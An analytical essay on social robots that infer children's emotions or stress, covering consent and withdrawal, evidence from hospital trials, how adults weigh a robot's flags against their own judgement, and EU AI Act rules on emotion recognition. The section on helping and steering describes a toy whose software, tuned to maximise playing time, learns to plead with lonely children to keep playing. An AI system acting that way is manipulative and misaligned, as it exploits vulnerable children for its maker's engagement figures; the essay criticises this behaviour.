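Many children are also nervous around robots. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues report in *Humanoid Robots for Wellbeing Assessment in Children* that 89 per cent of 37 children in the Cambridge sessions felt some anxiety towards NAO. This figure overstates the problem, because it includes any child who answered anything other than "I do not feel anxiety at all" to even one of eleven questions. The more anxious half rated the robot lower as a confidant (a median of 30 points against 33), and as less likeable and less intelligent. The children answered all the questionnaires at the end, so it is unclear whether anxiety lowered their opinion of the robot or a poor opinion made them anxious.

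Fifteen of the 17 anxious children agreed to give the robot a fist bump, compared with 19 of the 20 calmer children. Children could press the robot's right toes for "yes" and its left toes for "no", but the team left out the "no" option for some activities so that every child would take part to some degree. The experimenters told children that they could take breaks, skip parts or stop. They did not describe the tasks beforehand, because this might have influenced the answers. That is a sound scientific reason, but it meant that a child who did not want to discuss sad memories had no warning before the robot asked for one.

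Refusing can be harder at school. Arriaga and colleagues warn that pupils may see a visiting researcher as another teacher and think that taking part is compulsory. If 24 of 25 pupils agree to a robot that monitors the class, the girl who refuses has to leave the room, sit where the camera can't see her or give in. Her classmates will notice, even if the letter home promised that refusing wouldn't affect her grades. Parents can be under pressure too. Professionals told Dogan and colleagues that refugee families may fear that what they share will affect their immigration status. Such families may find it hard to refuse a request that looks official.

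A real choice needs an acceptable alternative. One professional suggested asking a child whether she would like to talk to a kind nurse or play with the robot. This is a good question, but it combines two decisions. A child who chooses the robot has not, by doing so, agreed to let it infer her feelings, and it could play the same game with its emotion software off.

### Taking off the wristband

A child can take off a wristband, and some children in the Kaspar sessions refused to wear one at all. This dissent is clear and takes effect at once. If the robot instead measures pulse from the colour of the child's face, the child feels nothing and has nothing to take off. The child could turn away, but only if they knew what the camera was doing. Contactless sensing spares children an uncomfortable strap but removes their easiest way to refuse.

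A designer can restore some control by giving the child a shutter she can close or a large button that stops both the sensing and the game. She may need to practise using it. The interviewers in the bullying studies had each child rehearse saying "I don't know" and correcting a deliberate mistake, and an adult could practise "stop" with her in the same way. The interview manual also recommends asking again during a session, with a simple question such as "Hey, is it cool if I talk to you now?" If a child declines, the researcher may gently ask whether she is all right but should not record the answer. A robot that kept analysing her face to find out why she had refused would break that rule.

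Withdrawal is also difficult when a child is fond of the robot. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) describes a study of a consumer robot in the homes of autistic children, some of whom had to give it up for the experiment. The researchers sensibly checked at each stage that the children still seemed willing, and asked guardians to watch for signs of distress such as lasting sleep problems. If a family can stop the data collection only by returning the robot, the child's attachment becomes a reason to let it continue. Allowing families to switch off the sensing and keep the robot avoids this.

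### The child who does not speak

Some children can neither press a button reliably nor explain what they want, and one response is to exclude them. A participant in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of community views on well-being robots, suggested that children who don't understand the interaction perhaps should not use it. *Beyond Usability* (2026), another home study, admitted only children with basic receptive language and required their assent "when appropriate". Such rules protect children from studies they cannot follow, but also keep those children from any benefit and leave researchers knowing least about them.

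The alternative is to look for assent and dissent in behaviour. According to the international guidance that Arriaga and colleagues cite, all children can indicate both if researchers communicate suitably, for example by paying attention to gestures, posture and facial expressions. The professionals in Dogan's groups wanted an adult in the room to notice when a child had had enough and signal the robot to wind down.

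A child may sit quietly while her heart races. If emotion-sensing software detected distress that the adult had missed, it would give her a way to say no. It would be odd to reject the technology on the grounds that it ignores children's wishes when it might reveal the wishes of the children adults understand least.

But the software is weakest with these children, and the arousal it detects may be delight rather than distress. The robot also has to monitor the child to find out whether she objects to being monitored, which is circular. The most serious danger is that the software wrongly reports calm. A tired therapist who sees a boy push the robot away might carry on because the screen shows no distress, even though pushing it away is the plainest refusal he could give.

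The harm the software does depends on how adults combine its output with their own judgement. Suppose an adult notices 70 per cent of the children who want to stop and wrongly ends the session for 10 per cent of those who are happy to continue. The software flags 60 per cent of the children who want to stop and 30 per cent of those who are happy to continue, and its mistakes are independent of the adult's.

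| Rule for ending the session | Unwilling children who get to stop | Willing children whose session ends early |
|---|---|---|
| Adult's judgement alone | 70% | 10% |
| Either the adult or the software | 88% | 37% |
| Only if both agree | 42% | 3% |

Stopping a session only when both the adult and the face-reading program detect unwillingness is worse for unwilling children than using no software. Stopping when either one detects it catches more of these children, but ends more than a third of the sessions that children were enjoying. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a child who shows little outwardly may mislead both the adult and the program.

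In a better arrangement, a flag would prompt the adult to pause and offer the child a choice, such as two picture cards or an open door, and a calm score would never count as a reason to continue. Parents could permit sensing for this purpose only, and the robot would erase the scores after each session. If the child pulls off the wristband, the adult can take that as a refusal without checking a score.

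## Acting on an inferred state

Ending a game because a child may have had enough is among the mildest uses of an emotion or stress score. The same score could also prompt a teacher to come over, go into a school file or lead to a child protection inquiry. Evidence that is good enough for one of these uses may be far too weak for another.

### From a pause to a referral

| Response | Who benefits | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Can anyone undo it? |
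|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot changes its own behaviour | the child, and adults who need her calm | an unwanted break or song | she gets the ordinary session | yes, within seconds |
| The robot alerts an adult who is present | the child, if the adult can help | lost time and unwanted attention | adults who rely on alerts may watch her less | mostly, because the adult can look and see |
| Software writes the state to a record | people who look after her later | a wrong entry that strangers may believe | a gap that looks like calm | only if nobody has copied it or acted on it |
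| Somebody refers her to child protection | a child in danger | interviews, and a family under suspicion | the danger continues | hardly at all |

A robot that offers a song to a calm child wastes a minute, but unneeded help can also have small downsides. Van Roij and colleagues cite research suggesting that a robot's help with a task may reduce a child's sense of achievement. An alert has larger downsides, but it brings in somebody who can look at the child and correct the robot.

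Records are more dangerous than they look because wrong entries accumulate. Suppose the school detector described earlier, which flags 10 per cent of calm children, runs once a day and saves the result. If its errors fell at random, a girl who was calm on all 190 school days would have about 19 "distressed" entries by the summer. But the errors probably wouldn't be random, because software that misreads a child's resting face one day will misread it again the next. One calm child might collect a hundred entries and another none. A psychologist who opened the first child's file would see a pattern of distress produced by the software's mistakes.

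Nobody can fully take back a referral. An agency can close the case, but the parents will remember that the school suspected them.

Mild responses can also contribute to serious ones. If a robot logs why it offered a break or played a song, someone deciding on a referral may read that log a year later, even though the designer meant the inferred state only to trigger the mild response.

### Do robots calm children?

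In some studies, social robots have reduced people's stress. *Using the Social Robot NAO for Emotional Support to Children* (Rossi, Santini and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in a hospital emergency department in L'Aquila, Italy. Children aged 3 to 10 spent 15 minutes of their wait playing with NAO, playing with a nurse, or waiting with their parents as usual. Ninety-four gave usable saliva samples. Median cortisol in the robot group fell from 3.50 to 1.87 nanograms per millilitre, measured about 25 minutes after the session began, but fell only slightly in the nurse group.

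That is a large drop, but the trial measured only bodily stress. The team left out anxiety questionnaires to avoid slowing the department down. Almost all the children had minor complaints. Thirty-six of the 145 invited families declined, 15 of them because the parents did not want their child to interact with NAO, so the families who took part probably liked robots more than most.

NAO chose its songs, jokes and riddles based on the child's age and answers, and a doctor at a hidden computer typed in answers that the software had misrecognized. The result is evidence that a robot's company may help a waiting child, but because the robot never estimated stress, it is not evidence that detecting stress helps.

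*Inducing Calmness With Pocket-Sized Robotics* (Frederiksen, Støy and Matarić, 2026) tested the pocket-sized robot AffectaPocket with 18 Danish children aged 6 to 8. Each child stood for two minutes with the robot in a pocket, once with its vibration game on and once with it off, in random order. With the game on, the children's heart rates were 3.37 beats per minute lower on average, and they moved 38 per cent less. The design isolates the effect of the game well, since each child had the same robot both times. But standing still with a silent toy is dull, and the team accepts that another engaging game might have worked as well.

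The child starts this game by gripping the robot for three seconds, and the game stops soon after she lets go, so the software doesn't need to infer that she is tense. That inference would be difficult anyway. The light sensor that Datta and Frederiksen tested in the same robot model measured heart rate with a moment-to-moment error of 23 per cent. At these children's heart rates, that is about 22 beats a minute, more than six times the game's effect on heart rate.

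Knowing that a child is stressed would also be of little use without a response that works, and adults' intuitions are a poor guide to what works. Van Roij and colleagues tried a lower robot voice because low, steady voices seem to calm people in therapy, and ten adults in two small surveys had tended to rate the lower synthetic voice as calmer. After the LEGO game, the children who heard the lower voice rated their stress at 4.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.7 for those who heard the higher voice. The difference was not statistically significant, and 27 children are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but nothing in the result favours the lower voice.

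### What the pooled trials add

Reviews of hospital trials disagree about which outcomes robots improve. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses*, found 13 randomised trials and could pool seven. Pain fell by 0.89 points on 0-to-10 scales, but the pooled effects on anxiety, fear and distress were not significant.

The pain result is shaky. One trial with only 21 children carries 85 per cent of the weight, because the review gives its pain scores a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 1.9 to 3.1 in the other four trials. With so little spread, that trial's difference would have been highly significant, yet the review lists it as nowhere near significant. The most likely explanation is that somebody entered standard errors, which are much smaller, as standard deviations. After correcting this, the pooled fall is about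 0.8 points and the range of plausible values includes zero.

A second review found nearly the reverse. *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department* (Foster, Stinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across the review's ten trials of needle procedures with 815 children, robots reduced anxiety and distressed avoidance but had no significant effect on pain or fear. *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety*, a review of robots used around surgery, also finds the clearest benefit for anxiety after the operation.

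Who does the rating may explain some of this. Hsu and colleagues relied on children's own reports, whereas they say earlier reviews mixed these with observers' ratings. Observers can see whether a robot is in the room and may expect the child beside it to be calmer. Alternatively, the observers may be right, and robots may change how children behave more than how they feel. The trials can't distinguish between these two explanations.

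### A robot that estimates anxiety

Foster and colleagues have come closest to building a hospital robot that acts on an inferred state. Their robot, a NAO, keeps a child company while a nurse inserts an intravenous line. The planning software stores the child's anxiety as "normal" or "high" and her engagement as "OK" or "low". The plan includes an anxiety test at set points, such as after the nurse has explained the procedure. If the result is "high", NAO distracts the child with a dance, leads a breathing exercise and then tests again. If she is bored but not anxious, it may offer her a choice of songs. If she is highly anxious and disengaged, it stops, because more noise could make things worse.

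Software estimates these states from a camera image of the face and head. The child may be wearing a surgical mask, and staff keep walking through the shot. Each estimate comes with a confidence value between 0 and 1. A research assistant with a tablet confirms or overrides the estimate, and the robot acts on that decision.

Hospital staff had told the designers that they most feared a robot that joked while a child was crying or carried on while she had a seizure. In usability tests with 25 children and their caregivers, families liked the robot, and a few caregivers said it took the pressure off them to distract the child. But it occasionally did not stop when told to. This was the most important fault, because the robot's safety depends partly on an off switch. The team worked through such faults before declaring the system ready for a trial.

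According to MedPath's *Canada-UK AI Study*, the trial was planned for up to 90 children aged 5 to 11 in Edmonton and Toronto, with half receiving usual care and half receiving usual care plus the robot. Ding (2025), in *Alleviating Children’s Distress Using Robots*, reported in February that a trial of the technology had recently finished, but Foster and colleagues described it as still under way that October. Its results have yet to appear.

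Even an impressive result would not show whether the inference helped. The children with the robot might do better because it dances, because it picks the right moment to dance, or because an attentive assistant is watching them and deciding how anxious they are. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to compare the same robot with and without the inference. The fairest version would give each child in the comparison group the exact sequence of dances and breathing exercises that another child's readings had triggered, so that the groups differed only in whether the activities responded to the child's own state.

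The gain from that link may be small. Suppose half of anxious children calm down with a dance and the other half with a breathing exercise. A robot that always dances helps 50 per cent of them, while one that picks the right activity 60 per cent of the time helps 60 per cent. A trial would need nearly 400 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

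There is limited evidence on how much the choice of activity matters. Foster and colleagues cite a vaccination study in which adapting the robot to the child's perceived anxiety improved distraction. But a trial in the review by Hsu and colleagues compared a NAO that taught coping strategies with one that simply distracted, and found no significant difference in pain or distress. If two activities work equally well on average, choosing between them helps only if some children do better with one and some with the other.

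| Study | Comparison | Did the robot act on an inferred state? |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | NAO, a nurse, or waiting | no, it used age and answers |
| Frederiksen and colleagues | same robot, game on or off | no, the child started the game |
| van Roij and colleagues | same robot, lower or higher voice | no, the voice was fixed |
| Faria and colleagues | none | yes, on faces and voices |
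| Foster and colleagues, usability tests | none | partly, since an assistant had the final say |
| Foster and colleagues, trial | robot plus usual care, or usual care | partly, as above |

No study in the table compares a robot that acts on an inferred state with the same robot when it does not.

A robot may not need to infer feelings. *Social/dialogical roles of social robots in supporting children's learning* (Rohlfing, Altvater-Mackensen and colleagues, 2022), a review of robots that help children learn language, says that a robot offering emotional support must at least detect whether the child is engaged, but that detecting the child's mood is "beneficial, but not essential". Engagement is also easier to check, since a teacher can see whether a child is still doing the exercise.

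### Alerts and the spike that passes

SafeSignals, a Qatar University system, is meant to warn adults before an autistic child has a meltdown. According to *QU team develops AI device to detect distress in autistic kids* (Varghese, 2026), wearable sensors track heart rate and sweating, other sensors monitor the surroundings for triggers, and software alerts parents, teachers or carers. The project's leader, John-John Cabibihan, says that in pilot sessions a robot gently re-engaged children when their stress spiked, and they calmed down.

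The article calls the system accurate but gives no error rates, number of children or comparison group. A comparison group is important because a child's pulse rises and falls all day, so an alarm set to go off at the top of its range will usually be followed by a fall, whether or not anyone intervenes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A robot that played a song at every spike would seem to work even if the song did nothing. The three girls who cheered up when NAO danced in the study by Faria and colleagues may be an example, and the Canadian robot's routine of testing, intervening and testing again is open to the same error.

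Alerts could still help someone who doesn't know the child, such as a substitute teacher who would miss signs that the child's usual teacher knows. But the usual teacher might become less watchful. Rohlfing and colleagues suggest that if a robot gives a child individual help with vocabulary, a teacher may feel less responsible for it. The same could happen with distress, and then no one would notice distress that the device missed.

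### "If it can tell, someone must act"

People who build these systems often argue that if a robot can tell that a child is suffering, someone must act. The full argument needs three premises.

1. The robot can tell that this child is suffering.
2. If anyone can tell that a child is suffering, somebody must do something.
3. Acting on the robot's result would help her.

The first premise is false of existing detectors, which only raise or lower the probability that a child is distressed, usually not by much. A weaker form of the argument survives, because a probability can also create a duty. Someone who hears a smoke alarm has to check the kitchen, even if earlier alarms were false, but doesn't have to evacuate the neighbors. Similarly, a weak flag obliges an adult to look at the child, and the adult can then decide what to do based on what they see.

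The second premise is too broad. A girl who has lost a game and a boy who misses his grandfather are both suffering a little, but adults are often right to leave such feelings alone or just stay nearby. The premise becomes plausible if "suffering" means distress that the child can't manage or that comes from something harmful, but a sensor that measures arousal can't distinguish that kind of distress from other kinds.

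The third premise can make detection unnecessary. If a song from the robot helps frightened children and does the others no harm, the clinic could offer it to every child. Detection is useful only when the help is scarce, like a nurse's time, or bad for children who don't need it, and those are the cases in which false alarms do the most harm.

The argument also leaves open who "someone" is. A hospital that installs a distress detector has nurses on duty, but a toy company that stores "sad" for the same child on 200 evenings has nobody whose job is to read it. One response is that the company should not collect scores it is not prepared to act on. An opponent could object that this rewards the company for avoiding its duty through deliberate ignorance. That objection would be serious if detection were reliable and looking after the child were the company's job. A school that refused to train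 its staff to notice neglect would deserve blame, but a toy maker that leaves out a weak classifier is not ignoring anything it could have reliably detected.

### When the child says "I'm fine"

A nurse asks the girl whether she is scared, and she says, "I'm fine," but the screen shows high anxiety. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than she deserves. Children are obviously vulnerable to this, since adults routinely discount what they say.

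Doubting a child is not always unjust. Young children do misreport some things, and a nurse who doubts the girl because her hands are shaking has a reason unrelated to prejudice. A useful test is to imagine an adult patient with the same screen and the same words. If the nurse would believe the adult but not the girl, she needs a reason specific to this child or this kind of question. The girl's age might be a reason to doubt her account of last month, but it is a weak reason to doubt what she says about being scared now.

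In a recent study, children's own pain ratings disagreed with software readings of their faces. In *Effectiveness of Socially Assistive Robots in Promoting Positive Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot controlled by a hidden operator visited 37 children in Taiwan in the day after tonsil or adenoid surgery. The children's median pain rating fell from 6 out of 10 before the visit to 4 afterwards, and a trained observer's ratings fell from 3 to 1. But software that scored the children's faces from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) gave negative averages in every phase of the visit.

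The study had no comparison group, so the robot may not have caused the improvement. The robot also gave the instructions for the pain scale, and the children may have understated their pain to be polite to it. Even so, their faces don't establish that they were hiding pain. A child with a sore throat may feel better than before and still look miserable, and the software was not designed to measure pain. For a nurse choosing a dose, the children's answers and the observer's ratings would both be better evidence than the face score.

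The girl may also say "I'm fine" to mean "I want to carry on" or "I don't want to talk to you about it", rather than to report how she feels, and she is entitled to say either. An adult can respect the answer without believing it by saying "All right. I'll be over here." This takes almost no effort and leaves her free to change her mind. The adult should avoid saying "The robot says you're upset", which forces her to dispute a machine's reading of her own feelings. Stronger action needs grounds other than the score, such as an injury or something she has said.

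### Confidence and protection

Teachers, doctors and therapists keep many of the secrets children tell them but disclose others. In the United States, state laws require professionals such as teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse. A careful therapist therefore explains at the start that she will keep what a child tells her private unless somebody is in danger.

If a girl tells a robot that her uncle hits her, the case is fairly clear. She has disclosed abuse, so an adult has to act, and someone should have told her beforehand that adults would hear what she said. If she tells it that she quarrelled with a friend, she doesn't need protection, and the robot's operator should not tell her parents.

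The hard case is when the girl says nothing. Suppose her pulse jumps whenever the robot mentions her uncle. She might be afraid of him, but she might also adore him, or he might be seriously ill. When she tells a secret, she at least chooses whom to tell. If adults act on her pulse, she may learn that keeping quiet doesn't keep anything private, which would give her good reason to avoid the robot and the people who brought it.

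The opposing argument is that the children in most danger are often those who can't speak up, so a rule of waiting until a child says something fails them. A counsellor can address this without revealing the reading by talking privately about home with every child in the group and not mentioning sensors. This gives the girl a chance to speak, and little is lost if the reading meant nothing. If she then discloses something, the counsellor acts on what she said. Waiting would be wrong if there were other signs of immediate danger, but those signs would justify acting even without the pulse reading.

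Automatic alerts work especially badly when a child is afraid of a parent. A robot at home would normally send its alerts to a parent, and if that is the parent the child fears, he learns that she is showing fear. A more accurate detector would make this worse. The robot could avoid the problem by not alerting anyone in the household about fear, though parents who bought it for reassurance might object.

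### Helping and steering

A robot that detects a child's boredom can suggest a new game to relieve it or to increase the play time its manufacturer tracks. The sensor, the boredom score and the suggestion might be identical in both cases.

A toy can end up pleading with lonely children without anyone intending it. If engineers set its software to maximise playing time, and "I'll miss you" makes lonely children stay longer, the software will come to use that line with them. A mood score lets the toy plead with a child when she is least able to say no, instead of pleading with every child alike.

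Human carers steer children too, and a teacher who livens up a lesson when the class looks bored is doing her job. Steering should be judged by whose purpose it serves and whether it ends when the child wants to leave. AffectaPocket does well on the second point. Its game keeps the child interested by getting easier until she succeeds, but it ends five seconds after she lets go. Publishing the rule a robot follows would be a good test for a toy company, since few would want to print on the box that the robot asks a child to stay when she looks sad.

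Hospitals are a less obvious case, because the child needs the needle procedure. Foster and colleagues' aims for the robot before the procedure include calming the patient and keeping her still. They also describe a study that compared a robot with scripted empathy to one that only distracted the children. Pain and distress did not differ significantly, but children were more willing to accept the procedure with the empathic robot, so the researchers suggested that it could be more clinically effective.

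Greater willingness helps everyone if it means one attempt with the needle instead of three. It is less clearly good for a child who was protesting about a problem the nurse needed to know about, such as numbing cream that hadn't worked. A robot that is very good at distraction might quieten that protest too, so the nurse should ask about pain before the dance starts, while the girl is still paying attention to her arm.

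### The adult who decides

The usual safeguard is to let a human decide, but its value depends on whether that person would ever disagree with the estimate. In the Canadian system, the research assistant who confirms or overrides the estimate has had a training session of up to two hours, and also controls the volume, watches the battery and moves the robot through the steps of the procedure. The estimate is already filled in when the pop-up appears, so confirming it is the easiest response.

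Experiments in other fields suggest that people often follow an automated judgement even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers were right only about 45 per cent of the time when the rating was wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task missed more of the events it failed to flag than people working without one.

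People can also trust a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. A teacher who gets a dozen false alarms in a week may mute the device instead of judging each alert.

None of these experiments involved children or robots. A nurse can see a frightened child much more directly than a radiologist can see a tumour, so she might be less likely to defer to a score. But people may also defer because they trust the institution. Foster and colleagues found that some caregivers extended their trust in the hospital staff almost automatically to the robot. A parent who thinks the hospital stands behind a score is unlikely to question it.

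The risk of blame also encourages nurses to defer to the system. If a nurse ignores a flag and the child turns out to be in trouble, the log will show that she overrode the system, but hardly anyone will ask why she followed a false flag. A sensible nurse will notice this and follow the flags, so the safeguard will not work in practice.

Deference would also make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose the software is right 60 per cent of the time, and the assistant corrects half its errors and accepts the rest. The confirmed labels will then agree with the software 80 per cent of the time, and one in five will be an uncorrected software error. Foster and colleagues hope to use the data from the hospital to improve their model, so the next model would train on those errors.

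The remedy is for the adult assistant to enter how anxious the child seems before seeing the robot's estimate. If the two disagreed, the assistant would look at the child again, and hospitals would record how often the second look changed the assistant's mind. This takes a few seconds, which a nurse holding a cannula may not have, so someone whose hands are free has to do it.

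## The legal line between an expression and an emotion

Having an assistant judge a child's anxiety before seeing the robot's estimate is useful only where the law allows the robot to make one, and in European Union schools it usually does not. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has since February 2025 banned selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans on sexual imagery to Article 5 but leaves the ban on inferring emotions unchanged.

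National authorities can fine offenders up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They have had this power since August 2025, but by early 2026 none had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. It is not always clear which authority would act. Ireland's bill would have its Workplace Relations Commission enforce the ban in employment and its data protection authority enforce "certain parts" of the bans, but it does not yet specify which parts, so a parent might not know where to complain about a school robot.

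Because there are no rulings, schools and robot makers have to rely on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

### From a smile to happiness

The European Commission distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion from it. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, because anyone can see a smile, but software that infers that a newsreader is happy performs emotion recognition. The same distinction applies to frowns, gestures and raised voices. Barrett and colleagues made almost the same distinction on scientific grounds when they recommended calling a movement a smile rather than an expression of happiness.

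| What the software reports | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "she is smiling" | no | anyone can see it |
| "she is happy", from her smile | yes | it is a conclusion about a feeling |
| "she has an angry attitude", from her posture | yes | a new name does not avoid the rule |
| "she is in pain" or "she is tired" | no | these are physical states |
| "she is anxious", from her pulse | yes | heartbeat is biometric data |
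| "she is sad", from what she typed | no | the words alone are not biometric data |
| "she is sad", from how she typed | yes | typing rhythm is biometric data |

Lawmakers probably excluded pain and fatigue to protect systems that warn drowsy drivers and pilots, which they give as an example. The exclusion has little to do with how well software detects these states. A program that identifies pain from a face also makes an inference, and a child may grimace from effort or disgust. Because of the exclusion, a hospital could use a poor pain detector without having to follow the rules on emotion recognition.

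A robot that acts on an expression without naming a feeling is harder to classify. For example, a tutor robot could offer a hint whenever a child's brows stay lowered for ten seconds, without any label such as "confused" in its software. The Act allows software to detect a lowered brow unless the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion. The designer could say that the robot only responds to the brow, but a judge might ask why she chose that cue. The obvious answer is that a lowered brow tends to accompany difficulty. Difficulty with a puzzle is arguably not an emotion, though, so this robot has a better defence than one that plays a cheerful song at every frown.

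The ban also covers only AI systems. An introductory passage in the Act excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A wristband that buzzes whenever a child's pulse exceeds 110 may therefore escape the ban, even if its maker calls the buzz a stress alert. This is odd, because a fixed threshold is likely to be cruder than a trained model.

### Biometric data that identifies nobody

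The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's examples include heartbeats, eye movements, gait, posture, brain activity and typing rhythm. Skin conductance is not among them, but it is clearly a physiological characteristic.

The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission limits it to systems that use such data. It takes this limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the same notion applies throughout the law. In the study by Faria and colleagues, analysing the children's voices would count as using biometric data, but sorting their transcribed answers would not. A school could therefore use a talking robot to analyse what pupils say about their feelings but not how they sound. A court could reject this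 limit, because the ban's wording allows a wider reading.

The GDPR has a narrower definition, under which data is biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. This suits the GDPR because its special rules on biometrics deal mainly with recognising who someone is. But a minute of skin conductance data would hardly pick one girl out of her class, so if the AI Act used the GDPR's definition, a wristband could label her "anxious" without breaking the ban. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Act leaves out the identification requirement because it also aims to cover systems that use biometric data for purposes other than identification.

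A manufacturer could challenge the wider reading in court by citing another introductory passage in the Act, which says biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition. But the same passage mentions recognising emotions as one use of such data, which fits the wider reading better. If the Commission is right, a pulse trace can be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. It may still get special protection under the GDPR as health data if it reveals something about the child's health.

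### Which side stress falls on

The Act's lists of emotions and physical states do not include stress. Because stress is partly physical, a manufacturer could argue that its detector measures a physical state, like fatigue.

The European Commission's examples mostly suggest that stress counts as an emotion. The Commission would let a university track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to detect "emotional arousal and anxiousness". It also does not accept health or safety as grounds for general monitoring of stress levels at work. If stress were simply a physical state, the ban would not apply and employers would need no such grounds. Another example is less clear, because the Commission says employers may not measure "anxiety based on measured stress levels", which treats stress as the measurement and anxiety as the emotion. The maker of a wristband that reports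 only "stress: 70" might argue that the device does not infer an emotion.

For a school, the safer interpretation is that the ban covers a stress score derived from pulse, sweat or a face. It does not cover reporting "pulse 104", because a pulse rate is not a claim about a feeling. The label "aroused" is harder to classify, because the Commission objects to detecting emotional arousal but a sensor cannot identify the cause of arousal. The same measurement could be lawful as a measure of exertion and unlawful once the manufacturer calls it emotional.

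It makes sense for the law to depend on a label because the label changes what adults do. A teacher who sees "pulse 104" may ask whether the girl has been running, but one who sees "stressed" may see no need to ask. A manufacturer could try to get around the law by calling its stress score "fatigue", but the Commission's refusal to let manufacturers rename anger as an attitude suggests that this wouldn't work.

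### A narrow exception

The European Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. It limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Toys and electronics also carry CE marks, so a robot's mark must cover its medical use. Monitoring general wellbeing does not qualify, and even a system for detecting depression or burnout among pupils or employees would remain unlawful.

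Safety covers life and health but not property. An employer could monitor stress or concentration if a lapse would pose a specific danger, such as when operating dangerous machinery. Any use must be strictly necessary and limited in time, scale and the people it covers. A school would also have to consider less intrusive alternatives and could not reuse the data for another purpose.

Under these conditions, a system's accuracy affects whether it is allowed. The Commission treats inferring that a student is furious and about to become violent as emotion recognition, so a school would need the safety exception to use such a system. By the earlier estimate for a special education classroom, nearly all aggression alarms would be false, so it would be hard to call the system strictly necessary. A system that outputs only "episode likely" might avoid naming an emotion, but the Act's definition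 also covers inferring intentions.

The Commission gives helping students with autism as an example of a medical use, and explains in a footnote that such systems could help pupils understand other people's emotions. In that example, the autistic child uses software that infers her classmates' emotions. A robot that infers the autistic child's own feelings, as in the Kaspar sessions, is a different case and would have to meet the general conditions for therapeutic use.

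### Four robots

| Robot | Does the school ban apply? | Main way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom tutor that detects boredom from faces | yes | use answers and response times instead |
| Therapy robot in a special school | yes, unless it meets the medical exception | a certified medical device for a specific need |
| Hospital robot that estimates a patient's anxiety | no | notice now, high-risk duties later |
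| Toy that infers moods at home | no | high-risk duties for the manufacturer later |

A manufacturer could not avoid the ban on a classroom tutor robot by replacing "bored" with "disengaged", because the Commission also prohibits schools from inferring pupils' interest and attention. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example in *Prohibited practices* that includes monitoring teachers. A robot whose camera covers the whole classroom could therefore also break the workplace ban.

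The tutor can still respond to wrong answers and long pauses. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission describes a learning companion for pupils with conditions such as autism and dyslexia. The companion adjusts the pace and offers breaks and stress-reducing exercises, and would not count as a high-risk system for evaluating learning. But the ban would apply if it used the child's face to decide when she needs a break. A language app on a pupil's own device may lawfully recognise her emotions if she chooses the app herself, but not if her school requires it.

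A special school is an education institution, so a therapy robot that infers a boy's emotions there needs the medical exception. A therapist using the same robot with him in a private clinic would not need it, though the system would count as high-risk. The difference is hard to justify from the boy's point of view, but the argument for it is that he can't easily avoid school and that information from his therapy could influence decisions about his education. A school could also keep the robot and switch off the emotion software.

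The hospital robot's patient is neither a pupil nor an employee, and the European Commission says the ban does not cover care robots used in medicine. But the robot's camera may also capture nurses, who are employees. The Commission accepts that a system may sometimes read employees' emotions by accident, but the hospital must take precautions and ensure that staff are not disadvantaged as a result. The ban would apply if the robot estimated pupils' anxiety in the hospital's schoolroom.

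Having an assistant confirm the robot's estimate does not change the robot's legal class. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that a high-risk system remains high-risk when a clinician reviews its output, because human oversight is one of the requirements for such systems.

The EU AI Act restricts emotion detection most at school and least in toys used at home. It exempts parents who use such a toy privately, although the manufacturer still has obligations. Article 5 also bans AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges. A toy that detects a child's sadness and pleads with the child to keep playing might not cause enough harm to be banned.

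### Telling the child

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform everyone exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) makes clear that this includes children, and that it applies even if the software analyses a recording later. Organisations must tell people about the system by the time they are first exposed to it. The information must suit the people receiving it, and can be spoken, written or shown as icons.

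The AI Act requires only that people be told the system is operating. A hospital robot could probably comply by telling a child, "I use my camera to guess how you feel." Data protection law requires more information, including the purpose, but the notice itself need not give the robot's error rate. The Commission also stresses that informing people does not make an unlawful system lawful, so a school cannot avoid the ban by putting up a sign.

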